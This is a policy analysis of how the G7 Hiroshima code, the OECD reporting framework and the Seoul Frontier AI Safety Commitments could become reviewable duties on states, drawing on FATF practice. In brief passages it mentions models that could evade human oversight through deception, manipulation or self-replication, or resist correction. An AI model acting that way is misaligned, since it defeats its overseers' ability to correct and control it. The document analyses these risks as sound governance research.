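The FATF also requires each duty to be in law or in other rules that the authorities can enforce. A voluntary code issued by an industry body does not count towards technical compliance, though assessors may consider it when they judge effectiveness. If AI reviewers adopted this rule, a government that relied on its developers' voluntary safety frameworks would fail on technical compliance, but it could still earn some credit for effectiveness if the developers kept their promises and the results were good.

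### Where conversion fails

Conversion cannot add content that the original duty lacks. Suppose a code tells each developer to decide for itself what level of risk is unacceptable and stay below it. A state can write this into law, and its authority can check that every developer has set a level and stayed below it. But if one country's developers set strict levels and another's set lax ones, both countries would pass. Reviewers would learn that the companies had followed their own rules, but not whether the public was safe.

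Banks also have discretion, since they can adjust their checks to each customer's risk. The FATF limits that discretion by setting minimum requirements, including the four kinds of check under Recommendation 10. Where the Recommendations require extra measures for a high-risk activity, countries must ensure that institutions apply all of them, and only their extent can vary. Drafters of an AI standard could add a similar minimum, for instance by requiring the state to set the risk levels or approve those that developers choose, but this would be a new rule that would have to be negotiated.

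Consent is a further difficulty. The FATF wrote both its Recommendations and the criteria that convert them, so its members could see what they would have to do. A government that welcomed a code of conduct for companies did not promise to legislate. If reviewers converted the code on their own authority, the new text would pass the addressee test but fail the acceptance test, so states would have to adopt the converted version themselves.

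### States without frontier developers

Most states host no company that builds frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). These states can still pass a law and give an authority the power to enforce it, but with nobody to inspect and no result to observe, the last two steps of conversion yield no evidence of success or failure.

One answer is to review such states on fewer points, and FATF practice offers some support. Assessors can rate a Recommendation "not applicable" in exceptional circumstances. A country can also choose not to apply some of the duties on financial institutions where the risk is low, but it must give assessors the evidence and analysis behind that decision. Assessors also weigh each shortcoming by its importance in the country, so a lack of rules for frontier developers would matter less in a state with no such developers.

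This flexibility has limits. The FATF does not accept a country's risks or circumstances as an excuse for poor implementation, and its assessors look at what a firm does, regardless of the firm's name or legal form. Under the same approach to AI, a government could not avoid the full review by calling its main developer a cloud provider or a research institute.

Trager and colleagues give reasons for keeping these states in the review. Running a model takes far less computing power than building one, so people in many countries can use the most advanced systems over the internet or download those that developers release openly. Someone could also steal a proprietary model. A biological agent designed with AI could be released far from where it was designed, and a developer might move to a country because it had no rules. Trager and colleagues also consider it uncertain how AI capabilities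 will spread.

These arguments support reviewing every state, but not on every point. A state with no frontier developer has no frontier models to test before release, but it may still have large data centres, companies that build products on foreign models, and people who misuse those models. Reviewers could reasonably expect it to know what large computing facilities it hosts, handle incidents, cooperate with foreign authorities, and have the legal powers it would need if a developer arrived. They could leave out the supervision of developers as long as the state showed that it had no frontier developer and they checked its evidence.

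A standard must not count inapplicable criteria as passes. Suppose eight of a standard's 20 criteria concern the supervision of frontier developers. A state without such developers that meets six of the other 12 scores 50% on the criteria that apply to it. Counting the eight inapplicable criteria as met would raise its score to 70%, and it might then outrank a state that supervises frontier developers with mixed success.

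Reviewing low-risk states later, as the FATF does, would save effort without changing the standard. An AI review could begin with the few states that host frontier developers. States could also get help with capacity. Trager and colleagues suggest that their proposed organisation could monitor firms directly for states that want the service, which would make participation cheaper for developing countries. Reviewers would then have to decide whether borrowed testing capacity counts towards meeting the standard. It probably should, provided the state's own authority can act on the results.

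### Precise criteria cost acceptance and age faster

Some of the tests conflict, especially checkability and acceptance. If a criterion requires an authority to test every model above a given amount of training compute before release, a government can tell before signing whether it would fail, and it may then press for looser wording or stay out. Almost any government could accept "appropriate oversight of highly capable models", but the reviewers would then have to argue over what this means instead of the negotiators. The FATF's first text gave countries a lot of discretion and the detailed criteria came later, which fits this pattern, though one case cannot prove that the order was necessary.

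States that host frontier developers have a particular reason to resist detailed checks. Trager and colleagues warn that governments might try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain other countries' AI technology. They propose that domestic regulators deal with the companies while the international body examines the regulators. These states would probably reject a criterion that required them to show reviewers a model's internal workings, but they might accept one that required their national authority to have access.

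Precise criteria also need more upkeep, as the outdated compute threshold in the proposal by Trager and colleagues shows. The FATF and the IAEA both keep their standards from becoming outdated by separating general rules from more detailed material. The FATF's Methodology can elaborate on the Recommendations but cannot amend or override them, and its separate guidance is only background for assessors. An AI standard could likewise put the duty to oversee highly capable models in a text that governments adopt, and the current threshold in an annex that a standing body updates. Governments would then have to trust that body with changes they had not yet seen.

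Frequent revision makes reviews harder to compare. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* cautions that evaluations under the 2022 Methodology use updated standards, while the FATF still applies the 2013 edition to countries from the previous round. A better rating in the new round may reflect a change in the country, a change in the standards or both. The FATF did give notice by publishing the 2022 edition for information before evaluations under it began.

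Criteria that specify results last longer. A requirement that the authority learn of serious incidents in time to limit the harm would still apply if developers changed how they train their models, while a compute threshold might not. But two teams could easily disagree about what "in time" means, so a standard built mainly on results would be harder to check. Separate ratings like the FATF's at least let readers see whether a low rating rests on a missing law or on the assessors' judgement of how the system performs.

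## The Hiroshima Process code and the OECD reporting framework

In May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima under Japan's presidency and started a joint process to agree guidance for it. The European Commission (2023) published the resulting code on 30 October. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and Next Steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the G7's digital ministers endorsed a larger package that included the code on 1 December, and the leaders later endorsed it too.

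The package also contains a set of guiding principles, which are easy to confuse with the code. *The Gender Code* (2025), a study of how AI governance texts treat gender, counts twelve of them. The principles are for everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, while the code is more detailed and is only for organisations that develop the most advanced systems.

Governments outside the G7 can support the process by joining its Friends Group. The group had 57 countries and one region by January 2026, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of the code's reporting scheme. Members support the general principles of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, a much smaller commitment than agreeing to a review of their own laws. A separate Partners Community of 27 international organisations and companies helps member governments put the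 process into practice.

### The 11 actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions, which fall roughly into four groups:

- **Reducing risk.** Developers should assess and reduce risks before and after release (action 1), look for vulnerabilities and misuse once a system is in use (action 2), and protect models from theft and insiders (action 6).
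- **Informing others.** They should publish what their systems can and cannot do (action 3), share information about risks and incidents (action 4), and disclose their policies for governing AI and managing its risks (action 5).
- **Content and data.** They should help users recognise AI-generated content (action 7) and protect personal data and intellectual property (action 11).
- **Wider contributions.** They should carry out safety research (action 8), direct AI at problems such as climate change and disease (action 9), and help to develop technical standards (action 10).

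Actions 1, 3 and 4 matter most for a national AI safety regime, since they cover testing, public reporting and incidents. Under action 1, developers should take appropriate measures to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle". Under action 3, they should "publicly report advanced AI systems' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Action 4 is weaker, because developers only have to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents".

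The explanatory text under action 1 is more specific than the action itself. It says developers should test their systems at several points, especially before release, using both their own staff and independent outside testers. The risks they should consider include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes bias, privacy violations and disinformation.

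The code is voluntary for companies and carries no penalties. It also leaves governments almost entirely free. The G7 presented it as guidance for companies while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and jurisdictions may take "their own unique approaches" to implementing it. The governments' one new promise was to develop proposals for monitoring whether organisations apply the code.

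### How the reporting framework works

In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento committed to developing a way to monitor the code and called on the OECD to design one. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the finished reporting framework in February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris.

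An organisation can take part if its home jurisdiction is a member of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group now joined to the OECD's AI work), or has adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. China does not appear to meet any of these conditions, so Chinese developers probably cannot submit reports.

The first version of the OECD reporting framework had 39 questions in seven sections: risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Organisations could answer at any length and could write about one model, the whole company or both.

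The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question and attest that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation is eligible, that it has left no question blank and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the organisation on its website, with a warning that a listing neither endorses the organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code. To stay on the list, the organisation must complete the questionnaire again within 12 months.

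The OECD can request supporting information, which it does not publish, and can delist an organisation that gives inaccurate information or acts against its own report. But it does not routinely check answers, so it would probably learn of a false one only if a journalist, a researcher or an employee exposed it. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, describes the framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

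A company's report does not go through the questioning and discussion that follow a state's self-assessment in a peer review.

### The first round

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. Bogen and colleagues examined the 24 it had received by late November. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States, and no other country had more than two. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part (OECD, 2025), as did Amazon.

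The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025) analysed 20 of the reports. It found that some developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards, and that larger technology firms tended to concentrate on systemic risks. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks.

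The reports were hard to compare. OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, attributes this to a broad definition of advanced AI, which allowed both frontier developers and small teams working on regional language models to submit reports. Participants asked for more structured answers, separate questions for different kinds of organisation and a shared glossary. They strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because it might penalise honest companies and discourage others from taking part.

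Bogen and colleagues found more serious problems. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information about particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", so companies could answer that they had a privacy policy without describing its contents. Most companies did not clearly separate existing measures from plans or pilots, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates.

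Developers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run) had the most to report, but some gave short answers with links to documents they had already published. A company can later change the linked page, which makes its practices hard to track from year to year.

A reviewer could not tell from the first-round reports whether American developers test for biological risks more thoroughly than Japanese ones, because the reports show little about testing beyond the fact that several companies do it.

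### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Model developers, application developers and deployers now focus on the questions relevant to their role. Several questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, and new questions cover AI agents. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version by its launch.

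The OECD (2026) asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next analysis. By November it said it would include reports submitted by 15 January 2027, so the full analysis is still to come. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, the first in a series of articles on the new reports, covers the 31 that arrived between June and September 2026.

The tick boxes do make the answers easier to count. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of those 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments of the whole system around the model, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. These figures are useful for spotting gaps, but they are based on what organisations report about themselves.

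Some frontier developers that pledged to use the first version of the OECD framework have not pledged again. African Eye Report's *OECD Launches Global Framework to Monitor Application of G7 Hiroshima AI Code* reprinted the OECD's original list of pledges, which included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list for version 2.0, published in May 2026, includes Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Mistral AI and Cohere, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. The companies not listed could still report, since the OECD accepts submissions throughout the year, and those that pledged might not.

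The rest of the new list includes a preparatory school, the Paris transport operator RATP and the online fashion retailer Zalando, which gives critics a reason to say that the OECD has diluted the framework. None of the three seems likely to build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If the OECD makes its questions easy enough for these organisations, it may learn less from the companies whose models could pose that risk.

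The OECD had practical reasons for the change. The French technology publication Alliancy observed in *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* that twenty-five reports in a year was a modest total for a G7 initiative. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said the simpler format would encourage small firms with fewer resources to take part. He also expected wider reporting to contribute to the adoption of AI, an economic aim that does little to answer the critics.

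A better safety argument for including deployers is that the company installing an agent often decides which tools and data it can use, so the developer cannot report on everything that might go wrong. Separate questions for each role should also keep the school's needs from determining what the OECD asks OpenAI.

The OECD's results seem more likely to be diluted than its questions. A figure such as 20 out of 26 counts a very small business and a frontier developer equally. The OECD could avoid this by publishing separate results for model developers. It could not so easily fix the absence of Anthropic and Google, which both answered the longer, open-ended questions in 2025.

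### Why a government might start with the code

Among the best-known texts on AI safety, the Hiroshima code has unusually strong political backing. The G7 includes the United States, home to most of the frontier developers in the first round, and the Friends Group extends support for the process well beyond the G7. The G7 governments negotiated the code themselves, so they would find it harder to dismiss than a list of company promises.

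That backing has lasted through several changes of presidency. In their May 2026 declaration, the G7 digital ministers commended the revised reporting framework and welcomed the growth of the Friends Group and its March 2026 action plan. They also planned talks on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare, and intended to include the OECD and members of the International Network.

The OECD secretariat has run peer reviews of states for decades, and it now has a working AI questionnaire and two rounds of answers. Reviewers could start with those answers to see what a country's companies claim to do, then ask the national authority whether it has checked the claims.

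Some of the work of turning the code into law may already have been done in Europe. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by two of the centre's staff, reports that 80% of the questions refer to requirements covered by the EU regime, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, show strong or partial alignment. A company that complies with EU law could therefore reuse much of its evidence, and a drafter could see how EU legislators worded similar duties.

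A government could also reasonably hope to make the code stricter over time, as the FATF's members did with their first Recommendations.

### The code against the six tests

As written, the code fails the addressee test because its actions are for organisations to take. The G7 does remind states of their existing duties under human rights law, but it does not tell them to pass AI laws or set up an authority.

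Its wording is also too loose for a review. Developers should take "appropriate" measures, use "robust" security controls and label content "where technically feasible". Two review teams could easily agree on whether a company had published a report, but they might disagree about whether its safeguards were appropriate. The code also doesn't define "advanced AI system" precisely, and says only that the term includes the most advanced foundation models and generative systems. The reporting framework's definition covers almost any AI system.

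The code covers risks better than it covers the parts of a national regime. It includes most of the severe risks that reviewers would want to examine, including self-replicating models, but it doesn't mention models that deceive their developers or resist correction. Actions 1 to 6 could supply many of the duties that a national law should place on developers, but the code contains almost nothing about the national authority's staff, its powers or its ability to test models itself. Under the code, developers should share information with public authorities "as appropriate", but it doesn't specify what the authorities should do with that information.

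The code comes closest to requiring a result when it says that systems should not "pose unreasonable risks". It does not define "unreasonable", so reviewers could not tell whether a regime had avoided harm through good design or luck. The reporting framework does not fill this gap, since the G7 and the OECD designed it to document what organisations do, and few of the answers contain evidence of whether those practices work.

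The code is well accepted as guidance for companies but poorly accepted as a standard for states. Supporting the process does not commit members of the G7 or the Friends Group to let others review their laws against the code. A government could defend having no AI law by pointing to the sentence about "unique approaches". China's absence from the G7 is another weakness, because a review without China would miss several important developers.

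The OECD questionnaire is better maintained than the code. The OECD revised the questionnaire within 16 months of launching it and has the staff to do so again. The code belongs to the G7, which has no permanent secretariat and changes its presidency every year. The G7 promised to update the code when necessary, but the version on the Japanese government's page, G7's *Documents of Achievement*, still has the 2023 wording. No body is responsible for settling disputes over what that wording means.

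### Rewriting the duty to report publicly

Conversion could fix some of these faults. Action 3, on public reporting, is a good one to try, because anyone can see whether a company has published a report. As a duty on the state, it might read:

> The state should require developers of advanced AI systems to publish a report on every significant new release, describing the system's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The state should check these reports and enforce the requirement.

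Reviewers could then apply three criteria:

1. **The law.** An enforceable rule requires developers to publish the report by the time of release and keep it up to date. The report must describe the tests for safety, security, societal and human-rights risks, the system's capabilities and significant limitations, its likely effects on safety and society, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail or misbehave.
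2. **The authority's powers.** A named authority can obtain the records behind a report, order the developer to correct it, and impose penalties suited to both small and serious breaches.
3. **The result.** The authority finds missing or misleading reports and has them put right, so that deployers and users have accurate information about the systems on offer.

The first criterion takes the contents of the report almost directly from the explanatory text under action 3. It adds the deadline, the authority and the penalties, so governments would have to agree to those.

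The first two criteria concern technical compliance, and reviewers could largely assess them by reading the law. For the third, which concerns effectiveness, they might list every significant release of the past two years and check whether each has a report. They could then choose a few of these reports, ask the authority for its files, and compare what was published with the developer's original test results. If a report was missing, they would ask what the authority had done about it.

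Governments would also have to settle several points that the code leaves open. They would need a threshold for advanced systems and a definition of a significant release, or a developer could avoid the duty by calling a new model an update. Full red-teaming results might help someone misuse a system, so developers should probably be able to give the most dangerous details to the authority alone. Because action 3 concerns releases, a developer that used a powerful model only internally would not have to publish anything.

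Drafters should also specify which risks every report must cover. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. The sample excludes several leading developers that are not publicly listed, so the proportions may differ for the industry as a whole. Still, the finding suggests that companies may omit some of the risks that matter most to a safety review if they can choose which risks to report.

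Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, would probably fall short on the second criterion, because its AI Promotion Act carries no penalties. Under the existing code, Japanese officials could defend their reliance on guidance as Japan's own approach. They could not use that defense under the converted text, which may give Japan and other governments with light rules a reason to resist it.

A similar duty in the EU shows why the third criterion is necessary. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed five published summaries and gave four a passing grade, but they found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They wrote in March, five months before the Commission could fine developers under these rules. Reviewers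 visiting Brussels now could ask whether the missing summaries have appeared, and what the AI Office has done about any that have not.

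## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit. They are narrower than the Hiroshima code because they apply only to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and they focus on severe risks. Each company that signed also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Anthropic had already published the first such framework in September 2023.

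### Three outcomes and eight commitments

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents. The companies grouped eight commitments under three outcomes:

- **Managing risk.** Companies assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training (I). They set thresholds for intolerable risk (II), explain how they will keep risks within them (III) and decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one (IV). They also keep investing in their ability to do these things (V).
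- **Accountability.** They assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to meet the first five commitments (VI).
- **Transparency.** They publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information (VII). They also explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing their models and frameworks (VIII).

Commitments II and IV matter most. Under II, a company sets out the thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It should explain how it chose them, give examples of intolerable situations and take advice from its home government "as appropriate". Under IV, the company commits in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot apply mitigations to keep risks below the thresholds.

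The companies also affirmed a list of current best practices, such as red-teaming and helping users to recognise AI-generated content. Most of these are already in the Hiroshima code, but the thresholds and the promise to stop are new.

### Who signed and who published

Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. The UK government last updated its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in February 2025 to add signatories. The table lists all 20 companies by headquarters country, with their position in early 2026.

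| Country | Published a safety framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | | Mistral AI |

Nine of the 11 American signatories have published a framework, but only three of the nine signatories from other countries have, and none of those three is Chinese. IBM and Samsung are partial cases. According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

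METR compiled its list of 11 frameworks when xAI had published only a draft, in February 2025, and NVIDIA had published nothing. A little over half of the signatories therefore seem to have met the deadline or missed it by at most a few months, and only NVIDIA has joined them since.

Some of the published frameworks leave out the main promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists which elements each of the 12 frameworks contains, without grading them. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine conditions for halting deployment, and eight conditions for halting development. Only six, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, contain all three, although commitments II and IV call for all of them. By that count, fewer than a third of the signatories had published a framework containing the core of the Seoul commitments by December 2025,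 and Anthropic has since changed its policy.

### What the governments promised

Governments at Seoul planned their own thresholds, which are easy to confuse with the companies'. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It contains the plan that Belfield cited, which was to develop proposals for severe-risk thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society before the summit in France.

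Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said in the government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would establish the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together to "set thresholds where risks become severe".

The ministers were more specific about the risks than the companies were. They named models that could meaningfully help non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight through deception, manipulation or self-replication. They also recognised their "role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions. This is the closest the governments came to accepting a duty that a peer review could examine, but it is weaker than a promise to establish those frameworks. China took part in the summit's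 discussions but did not sign the ministers' statement.

The governments missed their deadline for setting risk thresholds. The declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025 contained none, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it. A reviewer who wanted thresholds at that point would have had to use the companies' own.

### How the frameworks score

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not address, 50% if it addresses it moderately but with important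 gaps, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Frameworks score higher for saying that a company "will" do something than for saying that it "may".

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42 at 24%, while Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best available practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most of the companies could improve a lot without developing new practices.

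The frameworks did especially badly on the thresholds that the Seoul commitments depend on. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and none combined a level of harm with a probability. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't specify how likely such harm must be for the company to stop. No framework scored more than 50% on the commitment to halt development, and xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

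These scores measure companies' written frameworks, so a company would do well with a detailed framework that it ignored, and badly with a thin one even if its practices were careful. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a framework contained a given process but did not assess the quality of that process. They describe their criteria as aspirational and acknowledge that reasonable graders might disagree. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

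Rankings depend heavily on the rubric. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which looked at companies' safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Both results can be right, since they measure different things, but a government would have good reason to ask which rubric reviewers planned to use before agreeing to a review.

The higher figure sometimes quoted for companies' voluntary promises, an average of 54%, concerns those they made to the US government in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Its result does not directly measure compliance with the Seoul commitments and is not comparable with SaferAI's scores. The study also found that the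 White House created no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept their promises. Seoul only partly corrected this fault, in that companies promised to publish something outsiders could read.

### Companies choose their thresholds and can move them

Reviewers of states would have a more basic problem than low scores, because each company decides for itself what counts as intolerable.

OpenAI and Meta define their thresholds for biological weapons differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. If several models on the market can already help a novice, a new model with the same ability would cross OpenAI's threshold but might not cross Meta's, because the ability would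 no longer be unique. Under Meta's approach, a competitor's careless release can therefore make an otherwise unacceptable model acceptable.

Companies can also change their thresholds later. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, giving double the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Version 3.0 replaced this with acceleration "from historical rates". It also newly allowed the company to justify a release by comparing risks with those of competitors.

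xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capabilities. xAI published its final framework in August without those thresholds. The sequence does not prove that xAI moved its limits to suit the model, but no authority under the Seoul commitments could require the company to explain it.

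The signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve" as the science develops, provided that they publish updates with their reasons. Because this provision refers to the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", a company could argue that even its promise to stop is open to revision.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public promise not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards to keep the risks acceptable. It removed that pledge in version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to apply whatever others do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. The company wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the more ambitious safeguards "unilaterally".

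Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The world, it said, could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported still gave ambiguous results. The company also cited slow government action and safeguards that no company could manage alone. For example, a RAND report on protecting models from theft describes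 its strictest level as "currently not possible".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because this would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. It also shows that the pledge was weaker than many people thought. Since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

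They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they prefer an open admission to a promise the company would not have kept. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and it now publishes a report on its models' overall risks every three to six months. It also still promises to delay development either when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risks.

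Reviewers of the US regime would care more about who made the decision than about whether Anthropic was right, which they would not have to judge. Under the policy, the chief executive and another senior officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. The government has no part in this. By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy.

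### The case for building on Seoul

Despite these faults, the Seoul commitments give a drafter some things that the Hiroshima code does not, most importantly a promise to stop that covers development as well as release. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, particularly welcomed the companies' commitment to halt their models. A national regime for severe risks needs a point at which a developer must stop, and the Seoul commitments are a rare case of leading developers agreeing that such a point exists.

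The signatories also come from rival states. In *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the law firm Freshfields considered it particularly significant that both American and Chinese companies took part, given how differently their governments regulate technology. By contrast, Chinese developers probably cannot submit a report under the Hiroshima process. The evidence of Chinese support would be stronger if any of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, or if Alibaba and DeepSeek had signed. Still, a Chinese official could not easily dismiss thresholds as something only Western companies had accepted.

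Lawmakers have since begun to require safety frameworks like those companies promised in Seoul. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Each framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks. The Act penalizes developers that violate their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also require developers to create and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk.

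It is hard to know how much of this came from the Seoul commitments. Anthropic says its own older policy deserves some of the credit, and Williams and Freund agree that company frameworks provided a foundation for these laws. Seoul probably helped by spreading such frameworks from a handful of developers to a dozen.

California's law imposes legal duties where the Seoul commitments are voluntary, but it shares their central defect, which is that the developer still chooses the thresholds. A developer's legal framework can also differ from its voluntary one. Anthropic has a separate compliance document for its legal duties, so when it changed its voluntary policy in February, its legal obligations did not automatically change.

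### How the commitments do on the six tests

The Seoul commitments come closer than the Hiroshima code to specifying results. Keeping a model's risks below a set threshold is an outcome a regime could try to achieve, whereas avoiding "unreasonable" risks is little more than an aspiration. The weakness is that each company sets its own threshold.

The commitments focus on severe risks but do not list them, so each company chooses which to cover. Cohere concentrates on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and it explicitly excluded risks from autonomous or self-replicating models because it considered the research immature. The commitments also omit most parts of a national AI safety regime. The companies did not commit to reporting incidents to an authority, and they had no reason to address a regulator's powers or staff.

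The commitments fail the addressee test because home governments appear only as advisers and recipients of information. They also fail on acceptance, because 20 companies agreed to them but no state agreed to let other states assess it against them. The ministers' statement is a better starting point on acceptance because governments signed it, but it contains plans instead of requirements, and China did not sign it.

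Some of the commitments are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but even a developer may be unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic found with biological risks. The signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This is a sound drafting rule, but most signatories have not followed it.

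The commitments fail most clearly on upkeep, because no body interprets them, follows up on missing frameworks or revises the text. METR and SaferAI do some of this work on their own initiative, but neither can require companies to answer questions.

### Who should set the thresholds

Commitments II and IV are the ones most worth converting into a duty on the state. In the first version, the government sets the thresholds:

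> The state should set the thresholds at which severe risks from a frontier model become intolerable. It should prohibit developers from developing or deploying a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

In the second, companies propose and the government approves:

> The state should require every frontier developer to propose thresholds for severe risks. It should approve the thresholds only if they meet published criteria, and hold the developer to them until it approves a change.

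The same four steps of conversion apply to both versions, but reviewers would check different things:

| Step | The state sets the thresholds | The state approves a company's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires the conduct | One set of thresholds binds every frontier developer | No developer may train or release a frontier model without approved thresholds |
| An authority has power to check it | The authority can obtain test results, run its own tests and stop a model | The authority can do the same, and can also reject thresholds and block changes |
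| The authority does check, and acts | It has tested models against the thresholds and dealt with breaches | It has also given reasons for its approvals, treated developers alike and refused weak proposals |
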